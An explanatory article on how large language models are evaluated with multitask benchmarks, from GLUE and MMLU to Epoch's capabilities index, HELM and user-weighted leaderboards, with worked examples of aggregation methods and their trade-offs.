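# Multitask benchmarks for large AI models and the risks of evaluation by thousands of tasks

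## From one shared test to thousands of tasks

A multitask benchmark, or suite, tests artificial intelligence models on many kinds of problem, such as grammar judgements, arithmetic and medical questions, and usually reports the results as one score or ranking. Researchers use these tests to follow progress, and companies use them to advertise new models. They have become the standard way to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One of the first prominent suites had nine tasks in 2018. By the middle of 2026, a single public platform, Kaggle, held more than 10,000 tasks written by its users.

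### Tasks, metrics and leaderboards

A task is one kind of problem, together with its test items and a metric, which is the rule for scoring the answers. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes a simple task called SST-2. Each item is a sentence from a movie review, and the model has to decide whether the sentence is positive or negative. Developers may train their models on about 67,000 sentences that come with the right answers, but not on the roughly 1,800 sentences in the test set. The metric is accuracy, the share of test sentences that the model classifies correctly.

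Accuracy does not suit every task. In CoLA, where the model judges whether an English sentence is grammatical, one answer is much more common than the other, so a model could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. CoLA therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing.

A benchmark is a fixed set of one or more tasks with a metric, used to compare models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks the models by their results. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces the practice to the late 1950s and gives the recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do whatever they like with the training set, and have them compete on how their models rank on the test set. Funding bodies once used such tests to decide what to fund. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025),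 new machine learning methods now gain acceptance largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

Averaging results is an old practice too. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes TREC, a series of competitions for search systems that began in 1992. Results varied so much between search topics that the organisers averaged them over many topics. Every topic involved the same job, finding the relevant documents, so it was fairly clear what the average measured. That became harder to say once the jobs began to differ.

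### Why one task came to look too narrow

Before about 2018, a developer usually built a language system for one purpose, such as classifying sentiment, then trained and tested it on data for that purpose. Wang and colleagues objected that most such systems struggled with text from outside their own domain, whereas people use the same understanding of language for everything. Their General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) combined nine existing English tasks. These included classifying sentiment, judging grammar, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

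Wang and colleagues chose GLUE's nine tasks to reward generality. One task came with 393,000 training examples and another with only 634. A developer could train a separate model from scratch for each task, but the models for the smallest tasks would have very little data, and Wang and colleagues expected this approach to lose to a model that carried knowledge from one task to another. In their first experiments, a model trained on all nine tasks together did slightly better than comparable models trained on each alone. To enter the leaderboard, a developer ran a system on the test items and uploaded its answers to a website, which scored them and ranked the system by its average score across the nine tasks.

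GLUE was a hard test for little more than a year. The strongest system without pretraining (a first stage of training on large amounts of ordinary text) had scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special expertise. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *SuperGLUE*, which introduces a replacement benchmark of eight harder tasks. They kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE and put out a public call for others, which brought in about 30 proposals. They tried the suitable candidates on a BERT-based system and on human volunteers, and dropped any that were too easy for the machine or too hard for people without long training. One of the selected tasks pairs a short passage with a yes-or-no question that somebody had typed into Google. For example, the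 passage may describe the history of Barq's root beer, and the question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product (it is not).

The replacement did not last much longer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that the best models had essentially matched human performance on it, too, about a year after its release. This process ends in what is usually called saturation, when the best models score so close together that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

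SuperGLUE was also limited to tasks that already had public training sets. Developers still adjusted their models to each task before testing them, a step called fine-tuning, and they needed training examples to do it.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, removed that limit. A user could write a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model would attempt the task with no further training. A test whose prompt includes a few solved examples is called a few-shot test. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes these models as solving an open-ended array of tasks that depends on the prompt. A score on any one task covers very little of what people might use the model for. Adding a new task had also become easy, since it now required only test items.

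### From 57 subjects to 10,000 tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues took advantage of this at once. Their benchmark, usually called MMLU, has 57 tasks, each covering a school, university or professional subject such as elementary mathematics, US history, law or medicine. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing examinations. The paper reports that 14,079 of these are in the test set, while *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the now familiar figure of 14,042.

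Each prompt contains the name of the subject, up to five solved questions and a new question with four options. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Random guessing would score 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that, while the largest scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%.

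MMLU has six times as many tasks as GLUE but only a thirtieth as many test items. GLUE's nine test sets hold about 425,000 items, nearly all from one task about duplicate questions on the website Quora. Benchmarks became broader, but each task became a smaller sample of its subject.

The next step was to let anyone submit tasks. *Beyond the Imitation Game* introduced BIG-bench, which had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects from linguistics and childhood development to physics and social bias. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), reviewers checked each proposal against ten criteria, including whether its author explained why the ability mattered. Because models took the tasks without fine-tuning, even a task with very few examples could give a meaningful score, so a specialist could write a small one by hand instead of paying crowd workers to label a large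 one. Open submission also added tasks in languages other than English. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) collected more than 1,600 language tasks, each with written instructions for the model to follow.

Researchers then built programs that write test items. *Task Me Anything* (2024) describes a generator for models that handle images as well as text. It composes questions from a taxonomy of objects and their properties, and it can work out the right answers because the contents of each picture are known. It can produce over 750 million "tasks", but a task here is a single test item, not a separate ability. The figure is therefore comparable to the item counts of earlier image-and-text benchmarks, which ranged from 2,194 to 19,242, and is still enormously larger.

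Kaggle, a Google-owned site best known for data science competitions, has let the general public write benchmarks. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) announced the service on 14 January 2026. A user first creates tasks, which can involve anything from image recognition to writing code or using software tools, then groups one or more of them into a benchmark, picks the models to test, and gets a leaderboard. Kaggle provides free access to leading models up to a quota and keeps the exact outputs so that others can check them.

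Users had made more than 10,000 tasks by 4 June, according to Kang and Wang (2026), in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless*. The same announcement introduced a way for users to describe an evaluation in plain language and have an AI coding agent turn it into a working task. The total is almost certainly higher now. In late November, Google DeepMind added Humanity's First Exam to the site, a benchmark of 544 prompts that checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it launched with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still get wrong.

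### Many tests in place of a few

For a while, fewer tests counted as standard even as more became available. Ruder, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, describes a period when the standard set had shrunk to a handful: MMLU for general understanding, GSM8K for mathematical reasoning, and HumanEval for code. That period is over, and language models now have thousands of benchmarks, according to *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026). Developers use them very unevenly.

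Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. A few were widely used, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2025.

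This situation can fairly be called "polymorphic benchmarking", meaning evaluation by many differing and changing benchmarks instead of a few that everybody shares. It is as if each school set its own leaving examination and rewrote it every year. The examinations might suit the pupils better than a national one and be harder to cram for, but a university would struggle to compare applicants from different schools. Someone choosing between two language models has the same problem when their makers report different tests. Baack and colleagues are harsher, and think the benchmarks in these announcements now work more as material for a story of progress than as measurements.

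### Two ways to add up the results

Even when two models have been tested on exactly the same tasks, it may be unclear which did better, because the answer can depend on how the results are aggregated, or combined into one number. Two methods are common. The mean score is the average of a model's scores over all the tasks. The mean win rate is the share of comparisons, across every task and every other model on the list, in which the model scored higher, regardless of the size of the scores. With only two models, it is the share of tasks that each one wins.

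Suppose that models A and B take three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 60 | 71.7 | 33% |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 67% |

A has the higher mean, because its 25-point lead on the first task outweighs its two 5-point deficits. B has the higher win rate, because it wins two of the three tasks and the win rate ignores the size of A's lead. A is the better choice if a point is worth the same on every task and the user needs all three equally often. But points often are not worth the same. GLUE, for example, averages accuracies with correlation coefficients, and it is hard to say what five points of one are worth in the other. The win rate avoids that question, but it treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of 25. BIG-bench ranks models by their average, while HELM, a suite from Stanford University,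 has ranked them by how often they beat each other.

Benchmarks also differ in how they average scores. SuperGLUE gives every task equal weight, and Wang and colleagues say they did this because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting tasks differently. MMLU's overall accuracy pools the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more.

A single score lets a buyer or a research group compare dozens of models at a glance, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes technology executives reciting their company's MMLU figure to shareholders. Some people would rather not combine the tasks at all and prefer a score profile, which sets a model's results side by side without an overall score. GPT-3, for example, scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where it was barely better than guessing.

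A combined score leaves out more when the tasks rank the models more differently. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few underlying abilities were often enough to explain models' results across many benchmarks. If one such ability dominates, most tasks will rank the models in nearly the same order, and the choice between mean score and win rate will seldom matter. If the rankings differ as they do for A and B, that choice determines which model comes first.

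## The case for combining many tasks into one score

People who favour a combined score mostly accept that it loses information, but argue that somebody has to choose a model and a table of fifty results does not make the choice easier. Their case rests on four claims. A collection of many tasks depends less on any one flawed dataset. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the individual results. A shared number lets people compare models they cannot test themselves. And a scale built from many tests can stay useful after each of those tests has become too easy.

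Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes one of the best-known combined scores. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company concedes that the index may not suit every use, but is confident that it offers "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

### The precedent of processor tests

Computer buyers had a similar problem in the 1980s. Processor makers advertised their results on small test programs such as Dhrystone, which did little that real software does. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, retell the story from a talk by John Mashey, who helped create the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Marketing staff kept asking engineers to add a chip instruction that would make Dhrystone run well, which the engineers hated. By Mashey's account, the owner of a Silicon Valley bar challenged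 them to give him something better. When engineers from rival companies compared notes, they found they were all timing the same real programs, such as the GCC compiler and the Spice circuit simulator, on slightly different inputs. SPEC began because they wanted to do this consistently.

Church and Alonso think SPEC became influential because it answered a commercial question, which computer to buy, and because customers wanted "a simple credible number". SPEC first proposed two numbers, but even that was too complicated for the market.

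SPEC scores a machine by dividing the time a reference machine needs for each program by the time the tested machine needs, so a ratio of 5 means the tested machine is five times as fast. It then takes the geometric mean of the n ratios, which is the nth root of their product, so that the choice of reference machine cannot affect the comparison. Suppose machine A runs one program twice as fast as machine B and another half as fast. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25, so A looks 25% faster. With A as the reference, B looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which rates the two machines as equally fast.

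On this scale, a VAX 11/780 from 1978 scores 1 and a VAX 8700 from 1986 scores 5. Scores have grown about 50,000-fold over 40 years. Church and Alonso find it remarkable that anyone can say this without knowing who the users are or what they run, and they would like a comparable figure for AI models.

The scale has remained usable through repeated changes to its tests. SPEC (2026) released the latest suite on 5 May, with 52 test programs, most of them new. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, found in its first tests that the relative performance of current processors was much the same as before. That is good evidence that a scale can stay consistent when its tests are replaced. However, SPEC now reports four metrics rather than a single number, covering speed and throughput on two kinds of arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking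 suite*.

SPEC also had an advantage that AI benchmarks lack, because it measured every program in seconds. Mashey himself objected that SuperGLUE, like GLUE, averages different metrics together. He also examined a published table in which a model beat people on SuperGLUE overall. People were ahead on four of the eight tasks, and when he left out one unusual task, they were ahead on average too. Church and Alonso divided each score by the human score and took the geometric mean. This dealt with the mixed units, but the result still depended on the one unusual task.

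### Flawed datasets and noisy scores

Averaging over many tasks limits how much one flawed task can distort the score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for its three lower tiers. If a perfect model could score only 57% as a result, anyone relying on FrontierMath alone would be badly misled. In an average over 50 equally weighted tasks, the same flaw would lower that model's score by less than one point.

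Scores are also noisy, even on well-made datasets. A task's questions are a sample of those its author might have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 70% accuracy on 100 questions, this comes to √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese model solved 39.3% of 285 cybersecurity challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points, the same value the formula gives.

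Averaging over 50 independent tasks of 100 questions each divides the standard error by the square root of 50, about 7.1, reducing it from 4.6 points to 0.65. If two models have true accuracies of 70% and 67%, and their errors are independent, a single 100-question task will rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. The average over 50 such tasks will do so less than one time in a thousand.

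A single task with 5,000 questions would have the same standard error, however, so reducing noise requires more questions but not different kinds of questions. The reason to spread them over many tasks is coverage, because a score based on one task would reflect that task's flaws in full.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, and some are not. CAISI gave its models a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, on three mathematics benchmarks, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who did not know about the prompt would have got all three results wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not have helped. Even a weak link between errors matters a great deal. The table gives the standard error of the average, in percentage points, when the errors are independent and when the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1:

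| Number of 100-question tasks | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.5 |

When tasks share errors, going from 50 to 1,000 of them adds almost no benefit. Tests written by different authors and run with different software are less likely to share errors than tests from a single source, so variety matters more than number.

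### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average requires a score for every model on every task, but developers seldom report results on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks and has 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, fewer than one in five.

Their answer was a composite index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks even when models took different ones. The research group Epoch AI, where three of them worked, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues argue that a composite is needed because "even the best benchmarks are just narrow glimpses into what AI can do". A single test saturates at the top, and it cannot separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off. With a fixed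 number of questions, an author can put many at one level of difficulty and measure a narrow range well, or put a few at every level and measure a wide range poorly. Combining easy, medium and hard benchmarks avoids this trade-off.

Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The index now uses 59 and covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of these benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for 14. The last group includes MMLU and SuperGLUE, which are too easy for new models but still help to place old ones. Developers may report only flattering results. To offset this, Epoch uses its own tests and the outside leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too.

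Epoch adjusts the scores for guessing before it calculates the index. On MMLU, the 25% that guessing earns becomes 0, and GPT-3's 43.9% becomes about 25%. Epoch also corrects for known errors, so a score of 57% on the faulty version of FrontierMath would become 100%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the highest. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because a score near either end is little help in placing the model on the scale.

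Models tested on more than one benchmark then link the benchmarks. Suppose some models have taken both MMLU and GPQA Diamond and score much higher on MMLU, so MMLU must be the easier test. Other models have taken both GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath and score much lower on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder than GPQA Diamond. This puts all three tests on one scale of difficulty. A model tested only on easy benchmarks can then be compared with one tested only on hard benchmarks, even though the two have never answered the same question.

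The scale comes from a formula borrowed from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different examinations. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how quickly scores rise as models pass that difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score levels off near 100% for models well above that point and near 0% for models well below it, so the curve is S-shaped.

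Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%, on WeirdML and 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty better, but it is useful over a shorter range. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

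Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer estimates them all together. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty for extreme values, and the calculation took a few seconds. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one, and publishes the mean with a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The only data are benchmark scores, not release dates or training costs.

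The scale still has to be set, because the formula depends only on the gap between C and D, multiplied by the slope. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore chooses scores for two models, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, much as Celsius fixed the freezing and boiling points of water.

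### How well the index predicts

Ho and colleagues first checked whether the fitted numbers reproduce the scores. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on all benchmarks with more than 25. This is a weak test because the same scores were used in the fit.

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% did about as well as the S-shaped curve in a comparison that included cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. Both versions had a typical error of around ten percentage points. The index is therefore a fair guide to how a model will do on a test, but too rough to separate close rivals on that test.

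Dropping benchmarks made little difference to the long-run trend. In the full data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the claim that no single dataset determines the trend, but it does not show that the ranking of individual models is equally stable.

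Ho and colleagues also tested for gaming by comparing benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a result with benchmarks on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming. But they could have missed a moderate amount, because the two groups had only nine and ten benchmarks and a public report is a crude sign that a developer has trained for a test.

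The most persuasive check used a measure from outside the index. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The figure for FrontierMath was higher, at 97%, but it was based on only about ten models. METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so they no longer provide an independent check on it.

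Some predictions were wrong in a consistent way that a single number cannot represent. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified.

### Who uses one number

A long-lived scale lets researchers answer questions that they couldn't answer with any single benchmark. Epoch AI found, for example, that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Developers also find the index useful, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) relies on an in-house version of it. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that Anthropic included internal benchmarks, so its figures cannot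 be compared directly with the public ones.

Governments want to know how far a country's models are ahead or behind. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar formula. This formula has no slope, works on single questions instead of whole benchmarks, and gives equal weight to each of five domains. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

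CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. That would have been hard to conclude from the separate results, because the gap between DeepSeek V4 and the model it was compared with ranged from nothing on a mathematics competition to an estimated 39 points on cybersecurity challenges. But the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report made its model look about level with American models only two months old, so people can use a single score to settle a disagreement only if they accept the tests behind it.

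Buyers have practical reasons to rely on other people's tests. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), writing from inside the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains that a bank has to put a supplier through security and legal checks before it can test a model on its own data. It cannot do that for every new release, so Hudson combines public results from 452 benchmarks on 288 models. A benchmark gets more weight if it still separates the best models, if it has results for many models, and if it has results for recent ones.

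Hudson, though, gives models separate scores for 41 work activities and 38 areas of banking instead of producing one overall winner, because a model that leads in coding may handle customers badly. It still pools evidence, but not into a single average for every purpose. That seems better for a buyer who knows what the model will be used for.

### Weights set by hand, and four abilities in place of one

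The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than Epoch's. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine evaluations in four categories that each count for 25% of the total: knowledge work, coding, science, and general. The company also sets the weights within each category. Its own test of long office projects counts for 15% of the total, and a test of reading long PDF documents counts for 5%. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science, and 31.7 for general. Its total is 26.0, almost exactly the average of the four.

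Anybody can check that sum or redo it with more weight on coding. Artificial Analysis also runs every model under the same conditions, which avoids the gaps in Epoch's table. In the Epoch index, a benchmark's influence depends on how well it fits and separates the models, whether or not customers care about what it tests. However, Epoch can add a harder benchmark without starting a new scale, although older models' values may shift slightly. Artificial Analysis's weighted average doesn't provide a common scale across versions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points, but that 63 can't be compared directly with a 26 from version 5 because the two versions use different sets of tests.

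A Bayesian extension of the Epoch index, built outside Epoch in the summer of 2026, estimates four abilities instead of one. Its builders named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question answering. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions. The builders wanted to place people on the same scale as models, and one number could not do this because most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

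Estimating several abilities predicts withheld scores better than estimating just one, but it needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks contains a score. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that a new release is probably better than the last one. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some of the people and older models differently. For now, the lack of data is part of the reason to use a single score, however strongly the benchmarks turn out to be correlated.

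### What a score of 150 means

Epoch AI chose 150 as GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and says that "absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves". *General capability and capabilities generally* goes further and compares the index to IQ, where the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of each step. Ho and colleagues' comparison gives this some support, since a straight line fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve. Whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability is a separate, harder question.

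Epoch replies that anyone can convert an index value into expected benchmark scores, using the curve it publishes for each benchmark. By the formula above, a rise from 130 to 150 corresponds to a rise from about 23% to 59% on WeirdML and from about 4% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at just under 142, with actual scores of 78% on a set of difficult school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

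An ECI value can be converted into expected scores on many benchmarks, including tests the model has not been run on, which is a good answer to the objection that the number is meaningless. These expected scores are least reliable for specialised models, which Epoch says may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. They also cover only benchmarks, so a buyer whose work resembles none of them learns little from the conversion.

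## The case for reporting many results without one overall winner

A model that leads on average can still be a poor choice for a particular job. People who make this point support testing models on many tasks but object to adding up the results to name a winner, because the total hides trade-offs and rests on weights that readers did not choose. They would rather publish a score profile and let readers decide what matters. Hudson's separate scores for banking activities partly follow this approach.

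### HELM's grid of tasks and metrics

The best-known attempt is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which a team at Stanford University released in November 2022. Earlier suites mostly gathered existing or donated datasets and scored models on them for accuracy. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, began with a taxonomy, a structured list of what might be tested. It describes each scenario, their word for a task, by the job to be done, the language, and the kind of text, including who wrote it and when. They then chose which parts of the list to cover, so readers can see what they left out, such as every language except English.

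"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" selects seven metrics from a longer list: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Robustness and fairness are accuracy after changes to the input that should not matter, such as typing errors for robustness and a different dialect for fairness. Bias and toxicity are measured in the model's output.

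In Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, giving every model the same prompts. They used seven metrics and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric, or 87.5%. HELM raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96%. Before HELM, even the original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common.

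OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness, and was the most accurate model on all nine question-answering scenarios. But it scored 40.8% on one smaller task, deciding which papers belong in a systematic review, while several other models scored 97.5%. A research group screening papers would have done better with one of those models than with the overall winner. Another model, TNLG v2, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% in the robustness test.

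These striking cases were not typical. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across HELM's scenarios, so models usually ranked in a similar order on those three of the seven metrics.

Two years later, Microsoft researchers reached a firmer conclusion in *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared 12 models and found that none was best overall. Even within one geometry test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at ordering objects by depth and Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height. The researchers had chosen tests that were hard for at least about half the models, which makes such differences easier to find. They also compared old and new versions of the same models. In several cases, the new version failed more than 10% of the items used to check for lost abilities. A company that has built a product on the old version needs to know about these failures,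 which a rising average would not reveal.

### HELM's own ranking

Liang and colleagues published rankings all the same, one for each metric, based on the mean win rate.

In *HELM Lite*, the next version, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) moved closer to a single result. They kept only tests of capability and left safety to a separate benchmark. They dropped robustness and fairness because those scores had closely tracked accuracy, and calibration because probabilities were no longer available for many newer models. The full grid had also been expensive to run. They kept the mean win rate because they thought it "dubious semantically" to average different metrics, though they acknowledged that a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

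GPT-4 ranked first overall, but at least five other models each led a scenario, including Yi 34B on questions about stories, GPT-4 Turbo on medical examination questions, and Palmyra X V3 on translation. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 overall because it was worse at following formatting instructions. Formatting errors matter to a programmer whose software has to read the answers, but hardly matter to a person reading them.

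A later leaderboard from the same Stanford centre, HELM Arabic, uses a mean score instead. Stanford CRFM (2025) produced it with the company Arabic.AI. Arabic.AI's LLM-X model had the highest mean and led on six of the seven benchmarks, so the choice of method hardly mattered for first place. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ended new evaluations on all its leaderboards from 1 June 2026.

HELM's history suggests that a team can favor score profiles and still find it hard to publish one without an overall ranking. Other researchers have tried letting users make their own rankings.

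### Letting users set the weights

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its overall ranking depends on what visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted about 136,000 of these votes by subject. Around 30% concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them.

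Model rankings varied considerably by subject. The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance questions but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

Jung and colleagues built an interface in which a user selects subjects, gives some of them more weight, and sees the ranking change. Clicking on a result shows the prompts behind it. They illustrate it with an imagined team that is choosing a model for a tutoring app. One candidate is strong in mathematics and physics but weaker in history and languages, and the other is more even. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

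| | Mathematics and physics | History and languages | Equal weights | Mathematics school (80/20) | General tutoring service (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model | 80 | 55 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| Even model | 68 | 70 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

A school that mostly teaches mathematics gives that column 80% of the weight and should choose the specialist. The general service gives it 30% and should choose the even model, although it agrees with the school about every score. A leaderboard with equal weights would rank the even model first and mislead the school. The two models tie when mathematics gets about 56% of the weight, so users who are sure their own weight is well above or below that do not need to set it precisely. If one model had been ahead in both columns, it would have won under any weights.

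Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen subjects. Another saw that a Kimi model had won 100% of its comparisons in mathematics education, but dismissed the result because there were so few comparisons. Several liked being able to leave out irrelevant subjects. The study shows that people can use such a tool sensibly, but did not test whether they ended up with better models.

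Changing the weights also cannot correct errors in the data. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct, LMArena's voters chose it only 74% of the time. A school that gave mathematics all the weight would still be relying on those votes.

### Building a new test for each query

Users of that interface can choose only among predefined categories. ONEBench, from a group centred on the University of Tübingen, goes further by breaking benchmarks into single test items. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, give the example of a biochemist who types in "immunology" or "antibodies". The system finds matching items in a pool drawn from many benchmarks and ranks the models on them.

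Not every model has answered every item, and the items use different metrics. ONEBench therefore keeps only the order in which the models finished on each item. It then gives each model a strength, γ, using a formula called the Plackett–Luce model. When two models meet on an item, the probability that the first does better is

γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

so a model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 on 75% of items. The computer looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Two models that share no items can still be compared if other models link them, as in the Epoch index.

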